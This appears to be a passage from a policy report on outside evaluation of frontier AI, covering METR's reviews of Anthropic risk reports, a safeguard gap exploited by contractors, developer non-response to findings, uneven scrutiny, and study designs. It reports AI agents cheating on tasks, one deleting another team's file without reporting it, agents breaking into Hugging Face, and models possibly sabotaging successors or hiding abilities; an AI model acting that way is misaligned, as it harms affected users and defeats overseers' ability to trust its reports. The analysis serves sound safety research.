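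Outsiders who attacked the public version of a model would have encountered working classifiers. METR's review of the February risk report covered a different section, on automated research. Anthropic had left the contractor platforms out of the February report's analysis. In August, it changed the February rating from "very low" to "low".

To check whether anyone had misused the gap, Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search every message people had sent. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, which left 62. Staff read those and 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly reassuring about the 62, but less so about anything Sonnet 5 failed to flag. Anthropic wrote that finding the gap had made it think similar problems were more likely than it had assumed.

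An outsider did expose a separate problem on the same platforms. In April 2026 a tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models they weren't supposed to have. For about two weeks these included Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. In this case, a tip from someone who knew about the problem was more useful than outside testing would have been. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can now demand an outside audit of its risk reports, but had not done so when the August report came out.

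### What happens to most findings

METR's reviews are unusual because Anthropic invited them and answered questions. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, covers a much larger group of outside evaluations. It identifies 1,120 separate findings in 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

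A minority of the findings, 211, were about a specific danger. The researchers classified these as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that could be a credible safety hazard by the standards in developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86.0%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. Governments made some documented use of 40 of the 211 findings in policy, but took binding action in only one case.

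The 86% figure depends on a strict definition of a response. The company must have publicly documented a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly linked it to the finding. A developer that quietly fixed a flaw would count as not responding. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154 findings counted as having no response, they would have acted on 102 of the 179, or 57%. The study can't show how often companies make quiet fixes, because it covers only what the public can verify.

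A developer's failure to respond to a finding also doesn't show that its safety claim was inaccurate. The developer may have already disclosed the weakness in its system card, in which case the finding agrees with the claim. The evaluator may be wrong, or may have tested a model that the developer has since replaced. The developer might judge a real flaw too minor to fix, which could be a bad decision without making its published claims false.

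The Belfer researchers measured whether developers acted on risks, not whether their claims became more accurate. A developer can patch a model and leave a misleading claim in place. Anthropic's correction about training pressure, by contrast, made its report more accurate without changing a model or adding a safeguard, so on its own it might not count as a response under the researchers' definition.

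The study may also miss the most effective evaluations. If an outsider reports a flaw privately before release and the developer fixes it, the finding may never be published. Still, only 25 of 179 serious findings have a clear public response, so readers can't assume that a developer's claims reflect what outsiders have found.

### One deep review against many shallow ones

The corrections in METR's reviews depended on nonpublic material or on questions that only the company could answer. METR learned about the training pressure because it asked for details about a private checklist answer, and it could calculate the factor of 1.97 because it had the unredacted report. Additional organizations would not have found either by testing the public models.

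The two reviews of the August report support the same point, though less clearly. METR spent about half a person-year reviewing the research section and far less on the misalignment section, for which it had only the report to work from. The deeper review, of the research section, led to the more consequential public disagreement. But the two sections dealt with different questions, and the research section may have been easier to correct because it contained numbers.

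One exercise at Anthropic suggests that a reviewer can find a lot when it is free to search a company's records, even if it isn't independent. According to The Next Web, Anthropic let Mythos 5 search its internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to check a draft of the August report for omissions. In 24 minutes the model produced criticisms that Anthropic called fair, including that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic published the criticisms but did not fully address them. The review doesn't count as an outside check, because Mythos 5 is Anthropic's own model.

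Deep reviews have so far corrected developers' arguments more than their headline ratings. METR agreed with Anthropic's overall judgment of risk in October 2025, May 2026 and November 2026, even when it thought the evidence was poor. The ratings may have been right, "low" may be too vague to dispute, or reviewers who start from a developer's argument may tend to end up near its conclusion. When Anthropic did raise its ratings, it cited incidents and a broken safeguard.

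Relying on a single in-depth reviewer is also risky. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and a group with other expectations might have read the same ambiguous evidence differently. Anthropic redacted so much of the evidence that other experts can't easily tell whether METR made a mistake. A second organization with the same access could check METR's conclusions independently.

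These cases favor one deep review over many shallow ones for claims about what happens inside a company. For claims that outsiders can test, such as whether a safeguard withstands attack, many attackers may still be more effective. A deep review can also miss problems outside the part it examines. METR examined the February report's section on automated research closely enough to find a miscounted survey answer, while the classifiers were off on platforms that the report had left out. A second reviewer would probably have helped more by examining those platforms than by checking the survey again.

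## Models that few people examine

METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports that METR has published since 2023 on what AI models can do by themselves. Twelve cover models from OpenAI or Anthropic, which METR tested in partnership with the company. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese model families, which METR tested without the companies' involvement, and the latest of these came out in June 2025. None of the 15 covers a model from Google, Meta or xAI. The list doesn't include all of METR's work, but it gives a fair idea of where the best-known evaluator has spent its time.

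The finance results suggest that an extra evaluator might do the most good for models that few or no outside parties have examined, since losing an analyst mattered most for stocks that had few to begin with. But a model may get little attention because it isn't very dangerous.

### How unevenly scrutiny is spread

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) compared 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They scored the detail on each of seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of people who label data. Scores ranged from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to understand the result and put it in context). Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64.

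Part of this gap probably comes from how the researchers collected the reports. A developer's report scored zero on any subject it left out, but the researchers found outside studies by searching for each subject, so those studies would rarely score zero. The scores measure detail, not accuracy. The study also covers only social impacts, so it leaves out the work that METR, Apollo and UK AISI do with developers on dangers such as biological weapons.

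Outsiders examined American models the most, followed by Chinese ones. Reuel and colleagues think this is mainly because those models are more popular, but developers rarely publish the usage figures that would confirm it. The researchers chose models partly for their visibility, so their sample probably contains too few obscure models to show how little attention those get.

A well-known model can have neglected risks too. Only about 8% of developers' reports covered the working conditions of data labelers and content moderators. Outsiders hardly covered them at all, because the developer has most of the information. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of eight developers, found that neither Anthropic nor an outside group had evaluated Claude Sonnet 4.5 for chemical risk, although Anthropic had tested it at length for biological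 risk.

For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel and colleagues collected public results for 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs, which leaves about 900 where a reader could compare two sources. When sources can be compared, they often disagree.

That one party is often an outsider. The developer was the only source for 0.8% of pairs on safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% on benchmarks for AI agents. A typical safety score in the collection therefore comes from a single outsider whose work nobody has repeated.

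The collection covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and has results for about 1.4% of the 3.7 million possible pairs. Many of the missing pairs would make no sense, such as a medical quiz for a model that only writes code. Still, the average model has results on fewer than nine benchmarks. Actual coverage is probably more uneven, because the collection overrepresents English-language benchmarks and the largest models.

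### Cheaper versions and open-weight models

Developers often release a cheaper version alongside their best model, and the cheaper version may get fewer tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, publishes the company's own safety tests of 78 models on 17 benchmarks. It has 16 results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra but only nine for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, which came out at the same time. Because all the results come from Gray Swan, they don't show how many organizations examined each model.

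Skipping the cheaper version of a model would be harmless if it behaved like the more expensive one, but models in the same family can differ a lot. Astra and Sol are fairly similar. In Gray Swan's test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Sol in 1.1%. Attacks seeking help with chemical weapons succeeded on the first attempt 1.4% of the time against Astra and 2.3% against Sol. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, however, cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, so a test of one would have been a poor guide to the other.

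Open-weight models are easier for outsiders to examine because anyone can download them, so the developer can't refuse access. METR needed no help from DeepSeek to test its models. However, developers don't have to invite evaluators, and an organization that spends its time on partnerships with large developers may not examine other developers' models.

Modified copies are harder to evaluate because anyone with the weights can train the model further, and a little extra training may remove its refusals. Evaluators then learn almost nothing about the copy by testing the original model's safeguards. They can't test every copy, but they can make a dangerous one themselves and see what it can do, as OpenAI's staff did with gpt-oss. If the training is good enough, this one test gives a rough upper limit on what many unexamined copies can do.

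### Smaller developers and less-served languages

A small developer may have no staff to evaluate its models, and no outsiders may be interested in doing it. In the social-impact study, reports from France's Mistral averaged 0.32 out of 3 for detail and those from China's Z.ai averaged 0.29, while Google's averaged 1.30. Company size doesn't fully explain the differences, since the smaller company Cohere scored 1.0, ahead of OpenAI at 0.74 and Anthropic at 0.51. The scores don't measure whether the developers tested for catastrophic risks.

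Safety testing in languages other than English is more likely to be neglected because evaluators need suitable tests as well as access to the model. One person the researchers interviewed said that evaluation resources "can be not as rich for certain regions". An evaluator who wants to test a model in Yoruba may have to write the questions and find people who can judge the answers, which costs far more than running an English benchmark. The few available results suggest the work is worthwhile. In Gaikwad's experiment, a small Meta model gave no unsafe answers in English but gave some in other languages.

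### Models still inside the company

Unreleased models may have the fewest outside evaluators. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). By then the company's staff may have been using the model for a long time, and a misaligned model could already have sabotaged the training of its successor. Apollo argues that final-version testing could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

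METR's pilot assessment in early 2026 was a partial exception. Between mid-February and mid-March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. They also provided non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. The pilot covered two companies, Google and Meta, that do not appear in METR's list of evaluation reports.

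Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer took part. Until a company approved the release of its information, it could leave without public notice, so readers can't tell whether another company joined and dropped out. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies on capabilities or safety. This may have helped persuade them to take part, but it makes the report less useful for deciding which company needs more scrutiny.

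Access has since grown mostly at developers that already gave evaluators good access. When Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access in October, it was also in early discussions with several other organizations, including Hugging Face. More evaluators at Anthropic could check METR's conclusions, but they wouldn't help check the safety claims of a developer that gives no evaluators access.

### Large differences in behavior

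Gray Swan's cheating test shows how wrong it could be to assume that neglected models behave like well-known ones. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

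The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Two models that people can't download did even worse, with Grok 4.7 cheating in 50.9% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

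UK AISI had earlier run its own tests for cheating and found that every model it tested attempted to cheat. But The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* lists only five models, all from OpenAI or Anthropic. Gray Swan's ranking suggests that these two companies' models cheat the least. Choosing them made sense for tests of hacking ability, which matter most for the strongest models, but the results gave little idea of how bad cheating can get in other companies' models.

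None of this shows that a lack of scrutiny makes models behave worse. Google is well known, and one of its models had the highest rate. OpenAI and Anthropic may spend more on preventing cheating, and a company that takes safety seriously may also invite more evaluators. Outside scrutiny and good behavior would then be correlated even if scrutiny had no effect.

The cheating rates also don't measure the accuracy of safety claims. A developer that warned customers its agent cheats half the time would be making an accurate claim, even though the model behaves badly. To show that a lack of scrutiny leads to inaccurate claims, researchers would have to compare developers' claims about their models with the test results.

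Gray Swan's public contests are one way to spread attention more evenly, though only among the models someone chooses to include. Participants don't know which model they are attacking, so they can't put extra effort into the famous ones. In the November 2026 contest, which included 24 models, attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time against GPT-6.1 Terra and 11.4% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

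### What neglected stocks show

Finance researchers have also studied neglect, though their conclusions may not apply to AI models. Arbel and Strebel (1982), in *The Neglected and Small Firm Effects*, ranked companies by how many analysts regularly followed them. Shares in companies with fewer analysts earned higher returns. The standard pricing model of the time, which based a share's expected return on how strongly it moves with the market, could not explain the difference. Neglected companies tend to be small, and small companies' shares had also done well, but size did not fully explain the result.

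*Giraffes, Institutions and Neglected Firms* (Arbel, Carvell and Strebel, 1983) found a similar pattern among 510 companies over ten years. It measured neglect by how few financial institutions held a company's shares. Many institutions can't easily invest in small companies, so analysts have little reason to cover these companies.

One possible explanation is that investors want a higher return for owning something they know little about. Suppose people expect a share to be worth $110 in a year. Investors who want a 5% return will pay about $104.76 for it today. If the lack of research makes them want 10%, they will pay only $100, and on average they'll earn the higher return. Or the market may misprice neglected shares because too few people study them. Arbel and Strebel considered several explanations but did not test them.

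Neither explanation involves neglected companies misleading anyone. If analysts were too optimistic about these companies and investors believed them, investors would pay too much and earn lower returns, but the studies found higher returns. Investors might instead know that the forecasts are unreliable and allow for it. The neglected-firm effect is therefore about how investors price missing information, while Hong and Kacperczyk's result is about bias in forecasts, so neither finding is evidence for the other.

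The pricing effect may not carry over to AI. Investors bear the loss when a share falls, so they pay less for shares they know little about. If a poorly tested model helps somebody make a weapon, most of the harm falls on people who aren't the developer's customers. Customers therefore have little reason to demand a discount for that risk, and the developer loses little by testing the model poorly.

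A more useful lesson from finance is to check how much is at stake where an effect occurs. UCLA Anderson Review describes research by Givoly, Hayn and Lourie on market anomalies, such as mispricing when investors are distracted. That effect was real, but it occurred among smaller companies that together made up only about 5% of the stock market's value. Safety claims about neglected models could likewise be much less accurate than other claims and still account for little of the total risk.

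### Where the next evaluator should go

Suppose an evaluator can examine either a neglected model that no outsider has tested or a flagship that nine outsiders have. A simple way to compare the two is:

benefit = reduction in error × harm at stake

If each estimate of the risk, including the developer's own, has an independent error of 10 percentage points, the new evaluator cuts the typical error of the pooled estimate by 2.9 points for the neglected model and by only 0.15 points for the flagship. When these reductions are weighted by the harm a failure would do, the evaluator should choose the neglected model if a flagship failure would do ten times as much harm (2.9 against 1.5) and the flagship if it would do 100 times as much (2.9 against 15). The two choices are equally valuable when a flagship failure would do about 20 times as much harm.

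The answer changes a great deal with what the evaluator does:

| What the next evaluator adds | Gain, neglected model (points) | Gain, flagship (points) | Flagship is the better choice if its stakes are higher by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| An independent estimate | 2.9 | 0.15 | 20 |
| An estimate whose errors have a 0.3 correlation with the others | 1.9 | 0.05 | 37 |
| Independent evidence that also removes a shared 5-point bias | 4.1 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
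| A search for a flaw, with a 10% chance of finding it | 10 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| A search for a flaw, with a 1% chance of finding it | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

In the first three rows, the gain is the fall in typical error. In the last two, it is the increase in the chance that at least one outsider finds the flaw, assuming both models have one. An evaluator who would repeat what others have done should nearly always choose the neglected model. An evaluator who can correct a mistake that all the others share, perhaps by seeing the company's records, adds almost as much on the flagship as on the neglected model. So does one searching for very rare flaws, because nine people are still unlikely to have found them.

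Most flagships also have fewer than nine outside evaluators for any one risk. If the flagship had only two, an independent estimate would reduce the typical error by 0.8 points, and the break-even factor would fall from 20 to about 4.

Nobody knows the real ratio of stakes, but it could be very large for risks that depend on a threshold of ability, because most of the risk then comes from the few models that have crossed it. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, never broke into the UK AISI network that OpenAI's newer Astra models compromised every time. An error about Sol would matter little for that kind of attack, because Sol probably couldn't carry it out even if its safeguards failed.

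The stakes can also be high for a less capable model if people can download it or if it has many users. A developer can patch or withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded. A mistaken claim about an open-weight model therefore does lasting damage, and testing the model is much more useful before release than after. A cheap model may also have far more users than an expensive one, which matters for common harms such as bad medical advice.

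The strongest unreleased models combine high stakes with few outside evaluators, so there is little conflict between the two considerations. On these assumptions, testing them should take priority over both a tenth test of a public flagship and a first test of an obscure model. But only the developer can grant access. For an organization without access, the most capable open-weight models may be the best choice, since it can test them in depth without permission and publish whatever it finds.

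## How the effect of more evaluators could be measured

It would be easier to decide where to assign evaluators if somebody had measured how much an extra one improves a developer's safety claims. Comparing models that many outsiders have examined with models that few have examined would probably give the wrong answer.

### Why a simple comparison would mislead

Evaluators prefer popular and capable models, and developers have more reason to seek outside help with models they think are risky. The EU's Code of Practice reinforces this pattern. Its safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces as *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires companies that sign to arrange outside evaluations of their most advanced models, unless a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. Models with outside evaluators will therefore tend to be riskier and perhaps harder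 to judge. If claims about them are less accurate, the evaluators may not be the cause.

Selection can also make evaluators look more useful than they are, because a careful developer may both invite more of them and write more accurate claims.

The number of evaluators also affects how many flaws are found. Suppose that developers give every model a 20% chance of having a serious flaw, when the true figure is 40%. Some models get ten outside evaluators and others get one, and each evaluator independently has a 10% chance of finding a flaw that exists. Outsiders will then find flaws in about 26% of the heavily examined models and 4% of the lightly examined ones. Anyone who assumes that evaluators found every flaw will conclude that developers understated the risk of the heavily examined models by 6 points and overstated the risk of the others by 16, when they understated both by 20.

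Problems like these can hide a real effect, as they seem to have done in Hong and Kacperczyk's simple comparison of stocks.

### Turning claims and evaluators into data

A better study would score individual public claims, each dated and about one risk from one version of a model. Few claims are precise enough to score as written. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined developers' reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports of the time, but none stated concretely what evidence would have changed its conclusions about chemical and biological risk.

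Researchers would therefore have to decide for themselves what would count against each claim. They should do this without knowing the outcome or how many evaluators the model had. Reed and colleagues had two people score most of the tests separately and then settled disagreements as a group, and the same method would work here.

The evaluator count should include only outsiders who examined the risk in question before the developer published the claim. It also needs weights for access and overlap. Suppose four outsiders tested a model for biological risk. One had deep access and counts as 1, while three could only send prompts and count as 0.3 each, for a total of 1.9. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the adjustment for overlap used earlier divides the total by 1 + (3 × 0.3):

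weighted count = 1.9 / 1.9 = 1.0

With these invented weights, four evaluators who are only named in a system card count as much as one well-placed evaluator. Nobody knows the right weights, so researchers should choose several sets in advance and check whether the result changes between them.

The information needed to set the weights is often missing. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports by developers and outside groups from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 0.35 for describing the evaluators' access and resources, and 0.15 for integrity, which covers how the evaluators were chosen and who paid them. Researchers would have to ask developers and evaluators for much of the missing information. For the raw count, they could start from the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), which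 compares one model from each of eight developers.

### Outcomes that can be scored

A later change to a risk rating is easy to observe but hard to interpret, because a developer can change a rating without having made a mistake. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards even though its tests hadn't definitively shown that the model needed them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the company could not rule out that further testing would show that it did. If Anthropic had later relaxed the safeguards, the original decision could still have been right.

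Evaluators also cause some revisions. For example, METR's question about training pressure led to one at Anthropic. A false claim that few evaluators examine may therefore go uncorrected and look more accurate than one that was examined and corrected. Researchers should at least separate acknowledged corrections of earlier errors from revisions made in response to new events.

The EU code could help with this because it requires signatories to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and to explain how and why each report has changed. But the full reports go to the EU's AI Office and the public gets at most a summary, so the AI Office is better placed than outside researchers to run this part of a study.

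Researchers could also measure whether anyone breaks a safeguard within, say, six months of release. This is a fair test only if people try equally hard to break every model's safeguards. A blind contest like Gray Swan's could ensure that by having the same pool of attackers make the same number of attempts on each model.

The best way to measure accuracy is probably to compare a developer's forecast of a capability with the measured result, provided the forecast specifies the test. Reed and colleagues give an example in which the choice of test changes the result. On a virology test in which models pick a single correct answer, OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. The biosecurity group SecureBio later used a harder version, in which models must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. A claim that o3 was no better than o1 at virology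 would have been right only on the single-answer version.

Signatories of the EU code must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, which is the kind of forecast a study needs. However, the developer also judges whether a model has reached the tier and could delay that judgment to make its forecast look more accurate, so someone else should make the judgment for the study.

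### Forecasts that people have already scored

Nobody seems to have published a study that scores developers' safety claims or forecasts against outcomes. When signatories of the EU code decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin for uncertainty. One of the listed considerations for that margin is the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", which they can only guess at without such scores.

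Levermore (2023) scored experts' forecasts about AI in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, and judged that 10 milestones had happened when the forecasts implied 9. The median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.19, compared with 0.25 for someone who always says 50% (lower is better). To test for bias, Levermore shifted all the forecasts later by a factor of 1.5, which worsened the score to 0.26, and then sooner by the same factor, which worsened it to 0.27. The experts had therefore not been far too early or too late. The same test on developers' forecasts would show whether developers tend to expect dangerous capabilities too late.

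Forecasters who worry about AI can make the opposite error and overestimate how fast it will improve. The AI 2027 scenario predicted that by mid-2025 AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. The best actual score was 74.5%, according to *AI 2027 Tracker*. The tracker follows 53 of the scenario's predictions and found that most of those about capabilities were running late. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the scenario writers' review of their own record, put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. A developer that made the same error would overstate the danger of its next model.

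None of these forecasters was a developer judging its own product. The same is true of the forecasters in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, three-quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance that very advanced AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Both groups' records show that predictions can be scored, but they don't measure how accurate developers are.

### A worked example

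The merger study's method, difference-in-differences, would also work for AI. Suppose each developer states what share of a set of dangerous tasks its model can complete, and a separate team later measures the share. If the developer says 20% and the team finds 30%, the claim understates the danger by 10 points. Some models then lose an evaluator. All the numbers here are invented:

| | Average understatement before (points) | After | Change |
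|---|---|---|---|
| Models that lose an evaluator | 10 | 16 | +6 |
| Other models | 10 | 12 | +2 |

effect of losing an evaluator = (16 − 10) − (12 − 10) = 4 points

Claims about the models that lost an evaluator got worse by 6 points. Claims about the other models also got worse over the same period, by 2 points, perhaps because newer models are harder to test. Subtracting that change gives an estimated effect of 4 points for losing an evaluator.

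The calculation assumes that without the loss, both groups would have changed by the same amount. That would be false if, for example, the evaluator left because the developer was becoming more secretive. Researchers can partly check the assumption by comparing the groups in earlier periods, as Hong and Kacperczyk did for their stocks. If understatement in the first group had already risen from 8 to 10 points in the period before the loss, while the other group stayed at 10, half of the apparent effect could be a continuation of that trend.

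The departing evaluator can also affect the comparison group. Suppose it moves to the other developers and improves their claims, so that their understatement rises to 12 points instead of 13. The measured effect would still be 4 points, but the true effect of losing the evaluator would be 3.

### Too few developers

The merger study's estimates were imprecise even with 1,656 cases. The people who drafted the EU code's safety chapter assumed that its obligations would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

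Suppose that changes in understatement vary from developer to developer with a standard deviation of 10 points. With five developers in each group, the standard error of the estimated effect would be 6.3 points, which is larger than the effect itself. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need:

developers per group = 2 × (2.8 × 10 / 4)² = 98

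If the standard deviation were only 3 points, about nine developers per group would be enough, though even that is more than the code's drafters expected to exist. Scoring more claims from each developer would make the measurements more precise, but claims from the same company are not independent, since a new head of safety could change them all at once.

### Events that might serve as natural experiments

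Evaluators gain and lose access fairly often, but usually for reasons related to the risks they are judging. Companies chose whether to join METR's pilot assessment in early 2026, and those with more to hide had more reason to decline. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that the US government issued a directive restricting access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and partly because of a dispute over a possible jailbreak. If a suspected flaw leads to a change in access, that change can't show how access affects the accuracy of claims about flaws.

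OpenAI's GPT-5.6 raises the same problem. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes how, under government pressure, the company first released the model only to organizations the government had vetted. Fewer outsiders could test it at first, even though the government had singled it out.

A closer parallel to the brokerage mergers would be an evaluator closing because a donor runs out of money, or two evaluators merging and dropping duplicate work. Neither event would depend on whether a particular developer's claims were accurate. But one such event might affect only a few developers, so researchers would probably have to combine data from several.

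Government testing before release looks more promising in theory. In the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2, 2026), the White House told agencies to set a threshold of hacking ability above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Researchers could compare models just above the threshold with models just below it, because the two groups should be about equally dangerous but receive different scrutiny.

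Outsiders can't do this because the testing process that sets the threshold is classified. The framework for developers was also still unpublished in September, a month after the White House finalized it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* that the deputy director of the National Security Agency did not say which companies were taking part.

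A comparison over time has other weaknesses. The order added to existing scrutiny, because a federal center, CAISI, already had voluntary agreements to test major developers' models before release, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes. There would also be no control group if every leading developer took part, and Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only".

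One way around this is to compare different claims about the same model. The order's threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so if the new testing helps, claims about hacking should become more accurate relative to claims about biology. But models' hacking abilities improved very quickly in 2026, which could have made claims about them less accurate regardless of the testing.

The EU code has a similar timing problem. Most of the relevant developers have signed it, and the European Commission gained enforcement powers over all of them on the same day, August 2, 2026. Comparing models that had outside evaluators with models exempted as "similarly safe" would bring back the original selection problem.

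The code's other exemption is more useful. A developer may go without an outside evaluator if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint a qualified one. This could happen fairly often, since Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the pool of qualified evaluators as thin. If a developer found no evaluator only because they were busy that month, the lack of one would have little to do with the model. Researchers would have to exclude developers that hadn't searched very hard, perhaps by checking the justification each must give the AI Office.

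### Assigning evaluators at random

Random assignment would address selection directly, as it did for pollution auditors in Gujarat. The shortage of evaluators makes a lottery easier to justify, because some models will go without an extra evaluator anyway. The EU code also requires signatories to give an "adequate number" of outside evaluators free access after release, and to publish criteria for choosing them. If more qualified groups apply than a developer can accept, the developer could choose among them by lottery.

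Because there are few developers, researchers could randomize by risk within each model. The code lists four main risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each new model, researchers could pick two of the four at random and assign an extra evaluator to them. They would then compare the accuracy of claims about those two risks with that of claims about the other two. A developer's general honesty would affect both sets of claims equally.

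If the understatement of each claim varies independently around the model's average with a standard deviation of 10 points, detecting a 4-point effect with the same 80% chance would take (2.8 × 10 / 4)², or 49, model releases, which is far more achievable than finding 196 developers. The main danger is spillover. If an evaluator's arrival makes a company more careful about its whole report, claims about all four risks would improve and the effect would not show up in the comparison. Some models should therefore get no extra evaluators.

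The experiment could also vary when evaluators report. Some could give the developer their results before it publishes its claims, and others only afterwards, with the developer told in advance that the results are coming. If claims improve even when the results come afterwards, developers must be responding to the prospect of scrutiny, because they haven't seen the results when they publish.

### What scoring leaves out

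Catastrophes are too rare for any of these designs to directly score claims about them. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk per model is below even 1% would take 299 models without a catastrophe. Detecting whether an extra evaluator made developers' estimates of that risk more accurate would take many more models.

A short period without incidents is even weaker evidence. In its March review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) wrote that weeks of public use without a major incident had made it more confident that catastrophic risk was very low. Those weeks are reasonable evidence that the model doesn't misbehave often. But a model with a 10% annual chance of causing a catastrophe would go four weeks without causing one 99.2% of the time, and a model with a 0.1% annual chance would do so 99.99% of the time.

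Researchers would have to rely on proxies such as jailbreaks, capability scores and near misses, and each can mislead. A jailbreak may matter little if the model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. If a model hides an ability from both the developer and the team that scores the claim, the developer will get a good score for a false claim. Researchers can count near misses only if somebody notices them, which can take months.

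Developers may also change what they claim once they know that someone will check it. A company that used to state how often attacks succeed could instead call its safeguards "robust", which is too vague to check. Its remaining checkable claims might then become more accurate while readers learn less. A study should therefore also record how many checkable claims each developer makes, and whether that number falls when an evaluator starts checking them.
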